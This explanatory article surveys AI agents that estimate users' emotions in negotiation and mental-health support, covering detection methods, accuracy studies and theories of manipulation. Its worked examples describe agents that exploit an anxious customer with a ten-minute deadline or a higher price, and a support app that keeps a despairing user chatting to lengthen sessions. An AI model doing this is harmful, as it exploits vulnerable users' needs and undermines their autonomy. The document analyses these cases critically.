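# AI agents that model a user's emotional state in negotiation and mental-health support: uses, evidence and risks

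## What it means for an AI agent to model a user's emotional state

Some AI agents estimate how the person they are talking to feels and use that estimate to choose what to say or do next. Developers build them for negotiation, where a good estimate may help the agent get a better deal, and for mental-health support, where it may help the agent comfort someone or recognise a crisis. *Affective Computing*, Picard's 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Lab, proposed computers that recognise and express emotion, and gave a research field its name. Many of these agents now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

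In an invented example, a customer whose sofa arrived with a torn seam asks an online shop's chat agent for €400 back. The agent offers €200 in store credit. The customer replies that rent is due on Friday, apologises for writing again, and asks whether that is the best the shop can do. The agent infers that the customer is anxious. It could respond by offering the same €200 in cash, today. It could also predict that an anxious person will settle for less, and offer €150 in cash if the customer accepts within ten minutes.

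The other exchange takes place on a support app at 1:40 a.m. The user lost a job in the spring and has written to the app most nights this week. The earlier messages were angry, mostly about a former manager. Tonight the user writes that there is no point applying anywhere and that nobody would notice either way. The agent infers despair. It could ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide and give the number of a crisis line. It could also keep up a warm conversation until the user falls asleep, which feels kinder in the moment but may leave the user in just as much danger.

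### Estimating, storing, acting

Each of these agents estimates what the user is feeling, stores the estimate, and uses it to choose an action. An agent can do one of these steps well and another badly.

An emotional-state estimate is always a guess. Picard noted that a computer that "recognises" an emotion measures outward behaviour that probably goes with an inner state it cannot observe. The guess can be a label. *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a negotiating system for debt collection and other tense settings. For each message from the debtor, the system gives a language model the definitions of seven states (joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral), some sample conversations and the dialogue so far, and the model returns one of the seven.

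The guess can also be a pair of numbers: valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. The anxious customer is low in valence and high in arousal, while the person in the support chat is low in both. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) built a negotiating robot, described in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, that reads both values from the face, each on a scale from −1 to 1. They prefer numbers to labels partly because a label forces a choice that the evidence may not support, as when a knitted brow means concentration and the software labels it anger. A language model may instead carry the estimate only in its activations, the internal values it computes while it processes text, and change its tone accordingly without writing that the user seems sad.

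Identifying an emotion alone is of limited use. The shop's agent gains much more from working out that the customer is anxious about Friday's rent, expects a refusal and would prefer cash to credit. Psychologists call this wider ability theory of mind, which covers inferring another person's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five categories. Before each reply, its agent writes a short guess about both parties' states of mind, covering at least three of the five.

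An agent can store its record of a user's emotions as a simple list. The debt-collection system of Long and colleagues adds each message and its label to a running history, along with the emotions the system has displayed, and consults that history at the next turn. Agents that deal with a person over months need more. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal for assistants organised around a person's changing condition, separates several kinds of long-term memory. One tracks changes in mood, health and routine. Another links each past reminder or piece of advice to whether the person accepted it and whether it helped. The proposal would also let people distinguish what they said from what the system inferred, and make corrections.

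Storage matters because a wrong guess in a permanent profile can affect every later session, whereas within one conversation the next message may correct it. Even a correct guess, once stored, can help or harm the user. In the support chat, tonight's messages are alarming because the record of the week shows that the person has gone from anger to despair. From a similar record, the shop would learn that this customer accepts low offers when money is tight.

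### From an estimate to an offer

In negotiation, researchers make the acting step precise by giving each side a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good a deal is for that side. Keskin and colleagues compute it as a weighted sum of scores on the issues being negotiated. Suppose the shop gives the amount a weight of 0.8 and the form of payment a weight of 0.2. It scores the amount from 1 (pay nothing) to 0 (pay the full €400), and the form as 1 for credit and 0 for cash. The opening offer of €200 in credit is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 to the shop. Paying €200 in cash or €300 in credit would each be worth 0.4.

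Either change would be a concession, which is an offer that is worse for the party making it and better for the other side than that party's previous offer. Both changes cost the shop the same, but a customer with rent to pay may much prefer the cash. An agent that has understood this worry can therefore find the offer the customer prefers at no extra cost to the shop. It can also find the €150 offer, which is worth 0.5 to the shop and may be just enough.

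In the robot's case, emotion enters through a target utility, the value to the robot that its next offer should have. Part of the target comes from this rule:

target = U + A²·E − (1 − A²)·μ·ΔU

U is what the robot's own last offer was worth to it. E is an emotional signal computed from shifts in the person's valence and arousal. A, which starts at 0.5, measures how often the person changes bargaining behaviour after the robot has changed its own. ΔU is the recent change in what the person's offers are worth to the robot, and μ sets how strongly the robot reciprocates that change. If U is 0.6, A is 0.5 and the person's offers have not moved, an emotional signal of +0.2 raises the target to 0.65. A signal of −0.2 lowers it to 0.55, so that the robot concedes before talks break down. The robot combines this rule with a schedule tied to the deadline. The rule has three quarters of the weight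 halfway through the session and none at the deadline.

Support agents usually make no such calculation, and their responses are more varied. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, distinguishes changes of tone, such as showing more sympathy to someone in distress, from changes of content, where the agent alters or omits information because of what it has inferred. Changes of content are harder for the user to detect. Ding and colleagues include reminding, coaching, referring the person to a clinician, asking a clarifying question and staying silent among the agent's possible actions.

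### What the agent is for

The same estimate of a user's emotional state and the same memory can serve quite different ends, depending on the agent's objective, which is whatever the developer has built, trained or instructed it to maximise. That objective may or may not coincide with the user's interests.

The training method of Hwang and colleagues shows how the objective shapes a model's guesses about people's states of mind. A language model receives a social scene, such as two friends on a cold camping trip with one blanket, and a private goal for each friend. It writes two guesses about the friends' states of mind and two replies for each guess. A second model then plays the other friend for up to four more turns, and a third scores how far each friend got towards their goal, from 0 to 10. The researchers keep the guesses and replies whose average score across both friends is at least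 9, or the best available if none reaches 9, and train the model on them. The procedure therefore selects guesses that are useful, and accuracy matters only as far as it helps. Because the score averages over both friends, a reply that wins the blanket by leaving the other friend cold does poorly, though the same procedure would have favoured that reply if the researchers had scored only the friend who made it.

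The second model in that procedure, like the debtors in the work of Long and colleagues, is a simulated user, a language model that plays a person so that developers can train or test an agent without recruiting anyone. The debt-collection system's objective is more one-sided, because its updates don't account for the debtor's welfare. The system combines recommendations from three components, and after a successful negotiation it gives more weight to those that predicted well, with a larger increase when it has recovered more of the debt.

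Support agents, like bargaining agents, can have objectives that conflict with the user's interests. Street warns that a model able to predict its effect on a user's feelings may serve the user's short-term satisfaction at the expense of longer-term goals. For example, rewarding an agent for how people feel at the end of each chat gives it an incentive to keep the conversation warm rather than ask an awkward question about suicide. Ding and colleagues rule out engagement and dependence as measures of success for much the same reason.

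### Reading an emotion and displaying one

Picard classified computers in a two-by-two table by whether they can perceive emotion and whether they can express it. A machine can do either without the other, and many papers on "emotional" negotiation don't involve perceiving anyone's emotions. Perceiving a feeling also doesn't require having one. Street distinguishes understanding how someone feels from feeling it oneself, and modeling a user's emotional state requires only the understanding.

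In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) study how agents express emotion. A buyer agent and a seller agent haggle over consumer products, each with an emotion assigned in its instructions. An angry agent, for example, gets the label "anger" and is told to respond firmly, resist discounts and keep showing the emotion throughout. The researchers do not assume that the models feel anything, and they do not ask either agent to estimate what the other feels. *EvoEmo* (2025) likewise searches for patterns of displayed emotion that get an agent better prices. Such work is relevant to how an agent's tone can affect a negotiation, but it is weak evidence about what happens when an agent reads a person's emotions, so readers have to check which of the two a paper studies.

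Some systems do both. The debt-collection system estimates the debtor's emotion in order to choose which emotion its own next message should convey.

### Emotions as social information

The standard psychological explanation of why one person's displayed emotion changes what another person does is the "emotions as social information" account, which Gerben van Kleef proposed in 2009 in *How Emotions Regulate Social Life*. It holds that a display affects an observer in two ways. First, the observer draws inferences from it. Anger suggests that something has blocked the person's goals and that they blame someone for it, while sadness suggests that they have lost something and cannot cope alone. Second, the observer reacts emotionally, as when one person's gloom spreads to another, who then helps partly in order to feel better. Neither effect requires the display to be sincere. *The Social Effects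 of Emotions* (van Kleef and Côté, 2022) defines an emotional expression as a public display that suggests a feeling, whether or not the feeling is there, and applies the account to text as well as to faces and voices.

*An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2010) argues that people's emotional reactions to another person's emotion matter more when the two are cooperating, and their inferences from it matter more when they are competing. The paper groups sadness, disappointment, worry and fear as calls for help. These tend to bring help from a cooperative partner, but the paper says a competitor may take signs of weakness as "encouragement to go for a definitive win".

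The account describes human observers and only partly fits an AI agent. The shop's agent can rely on inference alone, because nothing in its design requires it to catch the customer's worry. Sympathy might keep a human clerk from using the ten-minute deadline, but the agent's restraint has to come from its objective or from written rules. When the agent displays an emotion in return, the customer can still both catch that emotion and draw inferences from it.

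### One estimate, two uses

Negotiation and mental-health support belong in one discussion because an agent can detect a person's emotions by the same methods whether it is their opponent or their helper. Anxiety and despair, for example, are both calls for help in van Kleef's sense. Long and colleagues apply one framework to debtors, patients waiting for surgery, injured disaster survivors and students who will not go to bed. A helper can also act partly as an opponent, for instance when a support app earns more the longer people use it.

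Modeling a user's emotional state raises three concerns. An agent that detects a user's fear or loneliness may exploit it to manipulate them instead of giving them reasons. Users may be uncomfortable having their emotions inferred, even when the inference is correct and the agent uses it kindly. They may also come to depend on an agent that always seems to understand them, and find it hard to use it less or turn to other people.

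Picard recognised the risk of manipulation early but was fairly unconcerned, because cinema, marketing and politics already manipulated emotion. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more concerned. In *Conversational AI for Social Good (CAI4SG)*, they place the most serious ethical and social risks, including dependence and manipulation, in the roles where an agent responds most fully to users' feelings. As a safeguard, Picard proposed that computers that read emotions should show people what they are reading. The customer with the torn sofa would then see the word "anxious" on the screen beside the ten-minute offer. That would make the pressure easier to recognise, but it might also make the customer more uncomfortable. It would do little to prevent dependence in the person who writes to the support app every night.

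## How agents estimate emotion, and how accurate the estimates are

Picard's safeguard helps only if the emotion word shown to the customer is correct. There are three ways to estimate the emotion: prompting a language model to state what the other person feels, reading the feeling from the model's internal activations, or computing valence and arousal from a face or voice. Published accuracy figures range from below 20% to above 90%, partly because some tasks are much harder than others and partly because researchers check the estimates against different standards. Some use another language model's label, many use the judgment of outside observers, and few use what the person reports.

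### Asking the model

The shop's agent could take the first route with two calls to a language model. The first prompt contains the conversation and an instruction to state what the customer feels and why. The model might answer that the customer is anxious about Friday's rent. The program then pastes this guess into a second prompt with an instruction to write the next message. The guess is text that is likely given the conversation and the model's training, and no step in the procedure measures what the customer feels.

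An early test of this ability in bargaining was *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). It uses 395 conversations in which two people, playing neighbours at a campsite, divide packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, a model must identify which items each person wants most (desire), what each thinks the other wants (belief), and what a given message is meant to achieve, such as building rapport (intention). None of the questions concerns emotion. GPT-4 was the best model on desire and belief, with 63% and 58% of answers correct, while three graduate students got 91% on each. The students answered all three kinds of question correctly for 44% of the pieces of conversation, and every model did so for less than 4%.

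Much stronger models have since replaced those, so the gap is out of date. One of their errors is still instructive. They often named a preferred item before the conversation had revealed any preference. High scores can also mislead. *Mind or Message?* (2026), a paper on negotiating agents, cites earlier work in which performance collapsed after trivial changes to theory-of-mind questions that left their logic the same.

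For emotion itself there are newer scores. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave 480 expert-written items to nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The English results were:

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Name an emotion that someone shows openly | 43% | 60% |
| Name an emotion that someone hides | 23% | 38% |
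| Predict an emotion | 32% | 55% |
| Judge what is socially appropriate | 57% | 69% |
| Rate how severe a psychological crisis is | 42% | 72% |

Hidden emotions were the hardest for every model. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the junior asks if the senior has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the junior's feeling as grievance, when the expected answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. They made the same mistake across languages, reading restrained resistance as hurt. A model could easily misread the customer with the torn sofa in the same way, when the customer politely asks whether €200 in credit is the best the shop can do.

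### Reading the activations

The second route estimates the user's emotion from the model's internal calculations, so the model doesn't have to write anything about the user. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier used to estimate one fact, such as the writer's emotion, from one of these lists.

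To build a probe, researchers run many labelled messages through the model, leave the model unchanged, and save the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a set of weights for each emotion, with one weight per activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and returns the emotion with the highest total. Suppose a layer produced only three activations, 2, −1 and 3. If the weights for "anxious" are 1, 0 and 0.5, the total is 3.5. If those for "angry" are 0.5, 1 and 0, the total is 0, so the probe returns "anxious".

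A linear probe is deliberately limited to a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so if it identifies emotion in new messages, the layer must already contain information about the emotion in an accessible form. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes a reply.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on several Qwen3 and LLaMA models, using about 400,000 short texts in seven categories (six emotions and neutral). The probes were small two-layer networks, which are somewhat more powerful than linear probes. Before any layer had processed the text, accuracy was 14%, which is chance for seven categories. In Qwen3-4B, it reached 64% a quarter of the way through the network, peaked at 80% three quarters of the way through, and fell to 79% at the end. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, it peaked at 78% halfway through. The small decline after the peak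 may occur because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, probes scored 72% and prompting scored 51%, but in Qwen3-8B the scores were 81% and 79%. A capable model can therefore state nearly everything that a probe can extract. But a probe can also detect an estimate that the model never writes down, which someone reading the agent's messages or notes would miss.

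The 80% figure should be discounted heavily because it largely measures the probes' agreement with another model on unusually clear cases. That language model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the labels and also rewrote or invented many of the texts to make their emotion clear. Fewer than a quarter of the fear examples are unaltered Reddit comments. One message in the paper is labeled "sadness" although it reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

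Linear probes did much worse on text people had written. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested them on eight collections, including tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and old German plays. Average accuracy was between 39% and 47%, depending on the model and on whether the text was English. The models and categories differ from Zhang and Zhong's, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but these results are a better guide to how accurate an agent would be on real messages.

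The highest accuracy figures come from the easiest task, choosing between two emotions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B to pick the emotion in Reddit comments from a list of 28 options, and it was right about 19% of the time. Classifiers trained on the model's activations told pairs of emotions apart with more than 90% accuracy, but Choi and Weber trained and tested them only on comments that the model had already classified correctly.

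There is better evidence that the activations have a sensible structure. In 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, the arrangement of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal more closely than expected by chance. Reichman and colleagues also showed that changing the activations changes the estimate. They trained a small add-on that shifts a model's activations towards a chosen emotion while mostly preserving the meaning of the text. On English text, it raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 named the chosen emotion from 9% to 83%. Whoever runs a model can therefore change its estimate of a user's emotion while leaving the user's words as they are.

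### How long the user's emotion stays detectable

Zhang and Zhong tested how long a user's emotion remains detectable in a model's activations as it writes a reply. They had two models write replies of up to 512 tokens, and trained a probe to recover the emotion of the user's original message from the activations at any point in the reply. The signal weakened as the reply went on but remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded sooner.

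The probe may be detecting the tone of the model's reply rather than a lasting representation of the user's mood. The model's activations at each point partly reflect the reply it has written so far, and a consoling reply suggests that the user was sad. Anthropic's researchers looked for a more lasting representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not find one.

### Whose emotion the activations represent

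In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that way. They averaged the model's activations across each emotion's stories, starting from the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave each emotion its own direction, called an emotion vector. They also removed patterns that are common in emotionally neutral text. They measured how strongly an emotion is present at a token by how far the activations there point along its vector.

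The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The vector reflects the danger of the situation, so anyone who used it to measure feelings would misjudge this cheerful user.

The same vectors are active during both sides of a conversation, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested whose emotion they represent. They wrote prompts in which the user's feeling should differ from the tone of a good reply, such as a user who calls the last answer useless. They compared activations at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The two sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 (1 would be a perfect match).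 Activations at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply much better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59). Claude seems to represent the user's emotion while it processes the user's words, then prepare a different one for its reply.

To separate the speakers further, the researchers generated dialogues in which each speaker's emotion was chosen independently. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and the same arrangement appears when the characters are called Person 1 and Person 2. During Claude's reply, the "other speaker" vectors represent the user's emotion. They also seem to include some of how the current speaker might react, so they don't represent the user's state alone.

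All these vectors are local, meaning they track the emotion relevant to the current words. The team also trained a probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. With 15 options, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time when the character was discussing a neutral topic. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, which suggests that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. Zhang and Zhong tested their long-lasting signal only on texts like those they had trained on, so it could have the same weakness. Claude can still retrieve the user's mood from earlier messages through a mechanism called attention, without representing that mood at every token.

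### Faces, voices and the objection from affective science

The third route uses a camera or microphone. Software finds the face in each video frame and passes the image to a neural network, which estimates valence and arousal. Developers train the network on images that people have rated on both scales. For voice, the software splits the sound into short stretches, measures features such as pitch, loudness and speed, and maps them to the same scales. Furious and delighted callers may both speak loudly and fast, so these features tend to indicate arousal better than valence. The agent can then use the current values, an average, or the change since its last offer.

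Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged the assumption that facial expressions reliably show emotion in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). Inferring anger from a scowl requires that angry people usually scowl and that people who scowl are usually angry. They argued that the evidence for both is too weak, because people express the same emotion in different ways and make the same face for different reasons. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), they say that software that tracks job applicants' faces may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning.

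Even professional actors do not use a standard facial expression for each emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors showed moderately consistent and distinctive facial movements only for fear, happiness and surprise.

*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) describes studies in which members of indigenous populations named the emotion in a face in their own words. Their labels did not match those from other cultures, and the only robust agreement was on valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). This favours an agent that stores ratings on these two scales instead of an emotion word. But anxiety and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so an agent negotiating for a shop may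 not be able to tell from the ratings whether a customer is worried about rent or angry and about to walk away.

Words are also unreliable evidence of emotion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people which emotions their own social media posts expressed. They compared the answers for 729 posts with readings by other people and by five language models from 2023 and 2024. They scored the readings with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and false ones. The models did better than people but still poorly, averaging 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the person who wrote the post, and 0.28 for other readers.

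One argument for emotion recognition is that facial expressions contain real information about how people feel on average. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos, and their facial responses predicted the average experience of each video very accurately. Individuals varied a great deal, however, so an agent estimating one person's emotion may not be as accurate.

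A more promising approach is to learn how each person expresses emotion. For example, a customer with a naturally downturned mouth might score −0.3 for valence at rest. A general system would rate this person as unhappy before the conversation began. A system that had learned this baseline would ignore the −0.3 and react only if the score dropped to, say, −0.6 after an offer. The negotiating robot of Keskin and colleagues adapts to each person's face in a similar way.

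Context can also help. People who judged the actors' photographs changed their readings when they also saw the scenario, though the new readings were not necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues, who could check accuracy, found that telling the language models an author's age group, gender and race improved their estimates only marginally. Knowing that the rent is due on Friday would probably help far more than knowing the customer's age. Choi and Weber used the geometry of a model's activations to measure how uncertain its reading of an emotion was. An agent with such a measure could ask the customer a question when it is unsure, instead of acting on a doubtful label.

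### What a wrong estimate costs

In the sofa negotiation, the shop can calculate how much it loses when its agent misjudges a customer. Paying €200 in cash is worth 0.4 to the shop, and paying €150 is worth 0.5. Suppose the customer would certainly accept €200, and that a failed negotiation, with a complaint to the bank and a lost customer, is worth 0. Offering €150 is then better for the shop on average if more than 80% of the customers who receive that offer accept it, so the agent can misjudge one customer in six and the shop still gains. Each customer it misjudges loses time and perhaps the refund, and each customer it judges correctly gets €50 less.

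The shop therefore needs to predict whether the customer will accept, and the customer's feelings matter only as a clue to that. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found a similar pattern for preferences. They had a small language model write down what the other side wanted, choose a move, and predict the response. Prompting alone lowered the model's average utility across four negotiation games from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on worked examples from a stronger model raised the figure to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on the same kind of examples without the written reasoning. The trained versions that better predicted the other side's next action got better deals, while accuracy about the other side's preferences made little difference. The study did not cover emotions, and the link is only a correlation, but it suggests how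 an agent could profit from a rough or mistaken idea of what someone feels. For example, the ten-minute deadline might work just as well on a customer who is merely busy.

In mental-health support, errors mostly harm the user, and missing despair is much worse than wrongly detecting it. If the agent mistakes despair for tiredness, it may say good night when it should ask about suicide. The opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary question. A cautious developer will therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are in danger, and the agent flags 9 of them along with 50 of the others. Of its 59 alarms, 50 are false, but it misses only one user in danger.

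False alarms still do some harm. Lv and colleagues found that most models overestimated the severity of a crisis when the signals conflicted. Several gave a raised risk rating to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. A user who gets a crisis line's number after every complaint may stop confiding in the agent, leaving it with less information for recognizing a real crisis.

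Outside a crisis, a support agent can often do well without an exact reading, because "that sounds really hard" suits grief, shame and exhaustion. In Lv and colleagues' English tests, Kimi-k2 ranked first of the nine models for its supportive replies, although it averaged only 47% on the recognition and reasoning tasks. GPT-5 averaged 54% on those tasks but ranked eighth for its replies, partly because it tended to move quickly to lists of solutions. *HEART* (2026), a comparison of people and models in support conversations, found that some models surpassed the average person in perceived empathy, but that they reproduced the form of empathy more faithfully than its function. A user's sense of being understood is therefore weak evidence that the agent has understood them.

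## When acting on someone's emotional state becomes manipulation

An agent can estimate a user's emotional state correctly and still act on it unfairly. The shop's two offers rest on the same correct guess, but most people would call the offer of €200 in cash decent service and the offer of €150 with a ten-minute deadline manipulative. The difference is harder to state in a way that also covers the support app, where nobody is bargaining and the agent may be trying to help.

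### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Such influence can cost people money, but Susser et al. think the deeper harm is to autonomy, the ability to make one's own choices.

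The ten-minute offer fits this definition. The customer sees the deadline but not the reason for it, and will probably assume it is shop policy. The deadline exploits the customer's worry by leaving no time to ask whether the shop would pay more. The cash offer also depends on an estimate the customer never sees, so secrecy alone doesn't distinguish the two. The deadline differs because it uses a need the customer mentioned to pressure them, rather than meeting that need as the cash does.

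In the support chat, a direct question about suicide is open, and the user can decline to answer. Keeping up a warm conversation until the user falls asleep is manipulative under this definition if the app does it to lengthen sessions, because the user thinks the agent is offering company for their sake and the method relies on their loneliness. If the agent offers the same company because it misjudges what the user needs, the mistake is dangerous, but it is hard to call it exploitation.

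Picard's safeguard of showing people the estimate poses a problem for this account. If the shop also told customers that anxious people tend to settle quickly, the influence would be open, and a customer with rent to pay might take the €150 anyway. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses cases like this to argue that manipulation can be open. In one case, Zaire, who works in online marketing, starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she still begins to have doubts.

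As Klenk reads Susser and colleagues, an agent has manipulated someone only if its influence stays hidden. By this definition, a customer who sees through the ten-minute offer has not been manipulated, even though the agent treated them the same way as everyone else. Klenk also objects that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is, and that it would tempt governments to teach the public to spot tricks instead of regulating the people who use them.

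Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that someone who knows about the pressure can weigh it like any other fact. If the person can't resist it, they would say, that is coercion, and if the person can but doesn't, they have acted on a poor reason. This is fairly convincing for a single offer from a shop, but less so for the support app. A user may know that the app's makers want long conversations and still be in no state to weigh that fact at 1:40 a.m. It would be odd to call this coercion when all the app has done is send a kind message.

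### Indifference to reasons

Under Klenk's proposed definition, an agent acts manipulatively when it aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons they have for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) states this in terms of function, which makes the definition easier to apply to AI agents because nobody has to settle first whether software can intend anything. For example, a video site's recommender has the function of keeping people watching, and nothing in the explanation of its choices refers to showing viewers why a video is worth their time.

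On this account, the ten-minute offer is manipulative whether or not the word "anxious" appears on the screen, because the agent chose the deadline only to improve the chance of a cheap settlement. More surprisingly, the offer of €200 in cash would also be manipulative if the agent chose cash and mentioned the rent only because customers tend to accept such offers, since it would again be indifferent to the customer's reasons. Klenk accepts such results, citing the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win.

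Two agents could therefore send the same message with only one acting manipulatively, and the customer couldn't tell which from the chat. Klenk tentatively suggests comparing the method an agent chose with the one it would have chosen if its aim were to reveal reasons. A developer could try this by giving the agent the same conversation and estimate, with an instruction to set out the customer's options as clearly as possible. If the new message leaves out the deadline, the agent hadn't originally included it to inform the customer. But the test would miss Gorin's politician, whose speech might be the same either way.

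Klenk admits that the definition may cover too many generative AI systems. A soothing tone that helps a panicking user breathe more slowly would often count as manipulation, because the agent picks it for its effect. Klenk replies that manipulation is not wrong by definition, and that parents, for example, may often be right to use it with young children. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why only the ten-minute deadline is objectionable if both it and the soothing tone are manipulative.

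### Exploitation, deception and coercion

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study led by Google DeepMind, takes a more practical approach. It treats manipulation as often, but not always, covert, and defines several related wrongs. Deception aims to make someone believe something false. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances.

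Their illustration of exploitation is a traveller with plenty of water who meets someone dying of thirst in the desert and charges a high price for a drink. Both are better off after the sale, but the traveller has still exploited the other person. The refund is a mild version of the same case. With rent due on Friday, €150 in cash may well be worth more to the customer than €200 in store credit, so the customer gains by accepting. But the shop still used the customer's need for rent money to keep €50. If the shop would still pay €150 after ten minutes, its agent has also deceived the customer. Coercion seems too strong a word while the customer can still take the credit or complain to the bank.

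In another of their examples, an online casino uses betting patterns to predict which players are addicted, and offers those players free bets when their cursor movements suggest they are about to leave. A mental-health support app could do much the same by waiting for a lonely user to type "good night" and then replying that it was hoping to hear more about their job search.

When the definitions don't settle a case, Gabriel and colleagues look at features of the situation such as the influencer's intent, how well the person understands the influence, who holds power, who gains and loses, and what people expect from the relationship. Expectations matter a great deal in comparing the shop with the support app, because people expect advertising and some hard bargaining from a shop but not from something that behaves like a friend or a therapist. A discount on an annual subscription from the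 support app, timed for when a user feels hopeless, would be worse than a well-timed sofa sale from the shop.

Gabriel and colleagues also warn that selective disclosure can mislead. They imagine a fitness assistant that claims to optimise the user's health and does so, but only alongside keeping the user engaged, or as a means to it. A shop's disclosure would be similarly partial if it displayed the word "anxious" but didn't mention its agent's target for refunds. To judge the offer, the customer needs to know the agent's goal as well as what it has inferred.

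### The same estimate with different objectives

To see how much the objective matters, suppose the shop also sells a sofa cover that costs it €40, and its agent may ask either €100 or €80. Half of the customers are anxious, and they are more likely than the others to accept either price. The expected profit is the chance of a sale multiplied by the profit on it.

| Price | Chance a calm customer accepts | Expected profit | Chance an anxious customer accepts | Expected profit |
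|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.4 | €24 | 0.8 | €48 |
| €80 | 0.9 | €36 | 1.0 | €40 |

An agent that can't tell anxious customers from calm ones has to ask everyone for the same amount. It would average €36 per customer by asking for €100 and €38 by asking for €80, so it asks for €80. An agent that recognises anxious customers asks them for €100 and still asks calm ones for €80, which raises its average to €42. Calm customers pay the same as before, so the whole increase comes from anxious ones.

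The anxious customers lose more than the shop gains. Of 100 customers, 50 are anxious, and all 50 would have bought the cover at €80. At €100, 40 of them buy it, paying €800 more in total, and the other ten go without. The shop loses €40 of profit on each of those ten, so it gains only €400 overall.

As with the refund, a rough estimate is enough. If the agent labels each kind of customer correctly with probability *q*, its average profit is:

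½ × [48*q* + 40(1 − *q*)] + ½ × [36*q* + 24(1 − *q*)] = 32 + 10*q*

This exceeds €38 when *q* is above 0.6. At 80% accuracy the shop averages €40, and one in five calm customers faces the higher price by mistake.

The harm depends on the mix of customers. If 70% were anxious, a shop that couldn't tell them apart would ask everyone for €100. Recognising the calm customers would lower their price to €80 and leave the anxious ones no worse off. With these numbers, giving the shop an estimate of customers' emotional state may help calm customers or hurt anxious ones, but it never helps anxious ones.

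Whether the higher price is manipulative also depends on why anxious customers accept it. Some may be willing to pay more because they need the cover before guests arrive, and any complaint in their case would be about exploitation rather than manipulation. Others may be too worried to compare prices, in which case the shop is profiting from their impaired judgement.

Now suppose that an agent working for the buyer has the estimate. It notices that its user is anxious and about to accept €100, tells the user so, and suggests comparing prices before answering. If this helps anxious users decide as calm ones do, they accept €100 with probability 0.4 and €80 with probability 0.9. The shop's agent can still identify every anxious customer, but doing so no longer increases its profit. It would earn on average €24 from each of them at €100 and €36 at €80, so it asks everyone for €80 and averages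 €36 per customer. Of the 50 anxious customers, 45 now buy the cover at €80, whereas 40 had bought it at €100.

An agent's objective therefore determines who benefits from its estimate of the user's emotional state, but not whether the agent manipulates. The buyer's agent could have kept its user from overpaying by inventing a story about poor stitching, which would have served the user's interests while deceiving them.

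### Why an agent should read emotions at all

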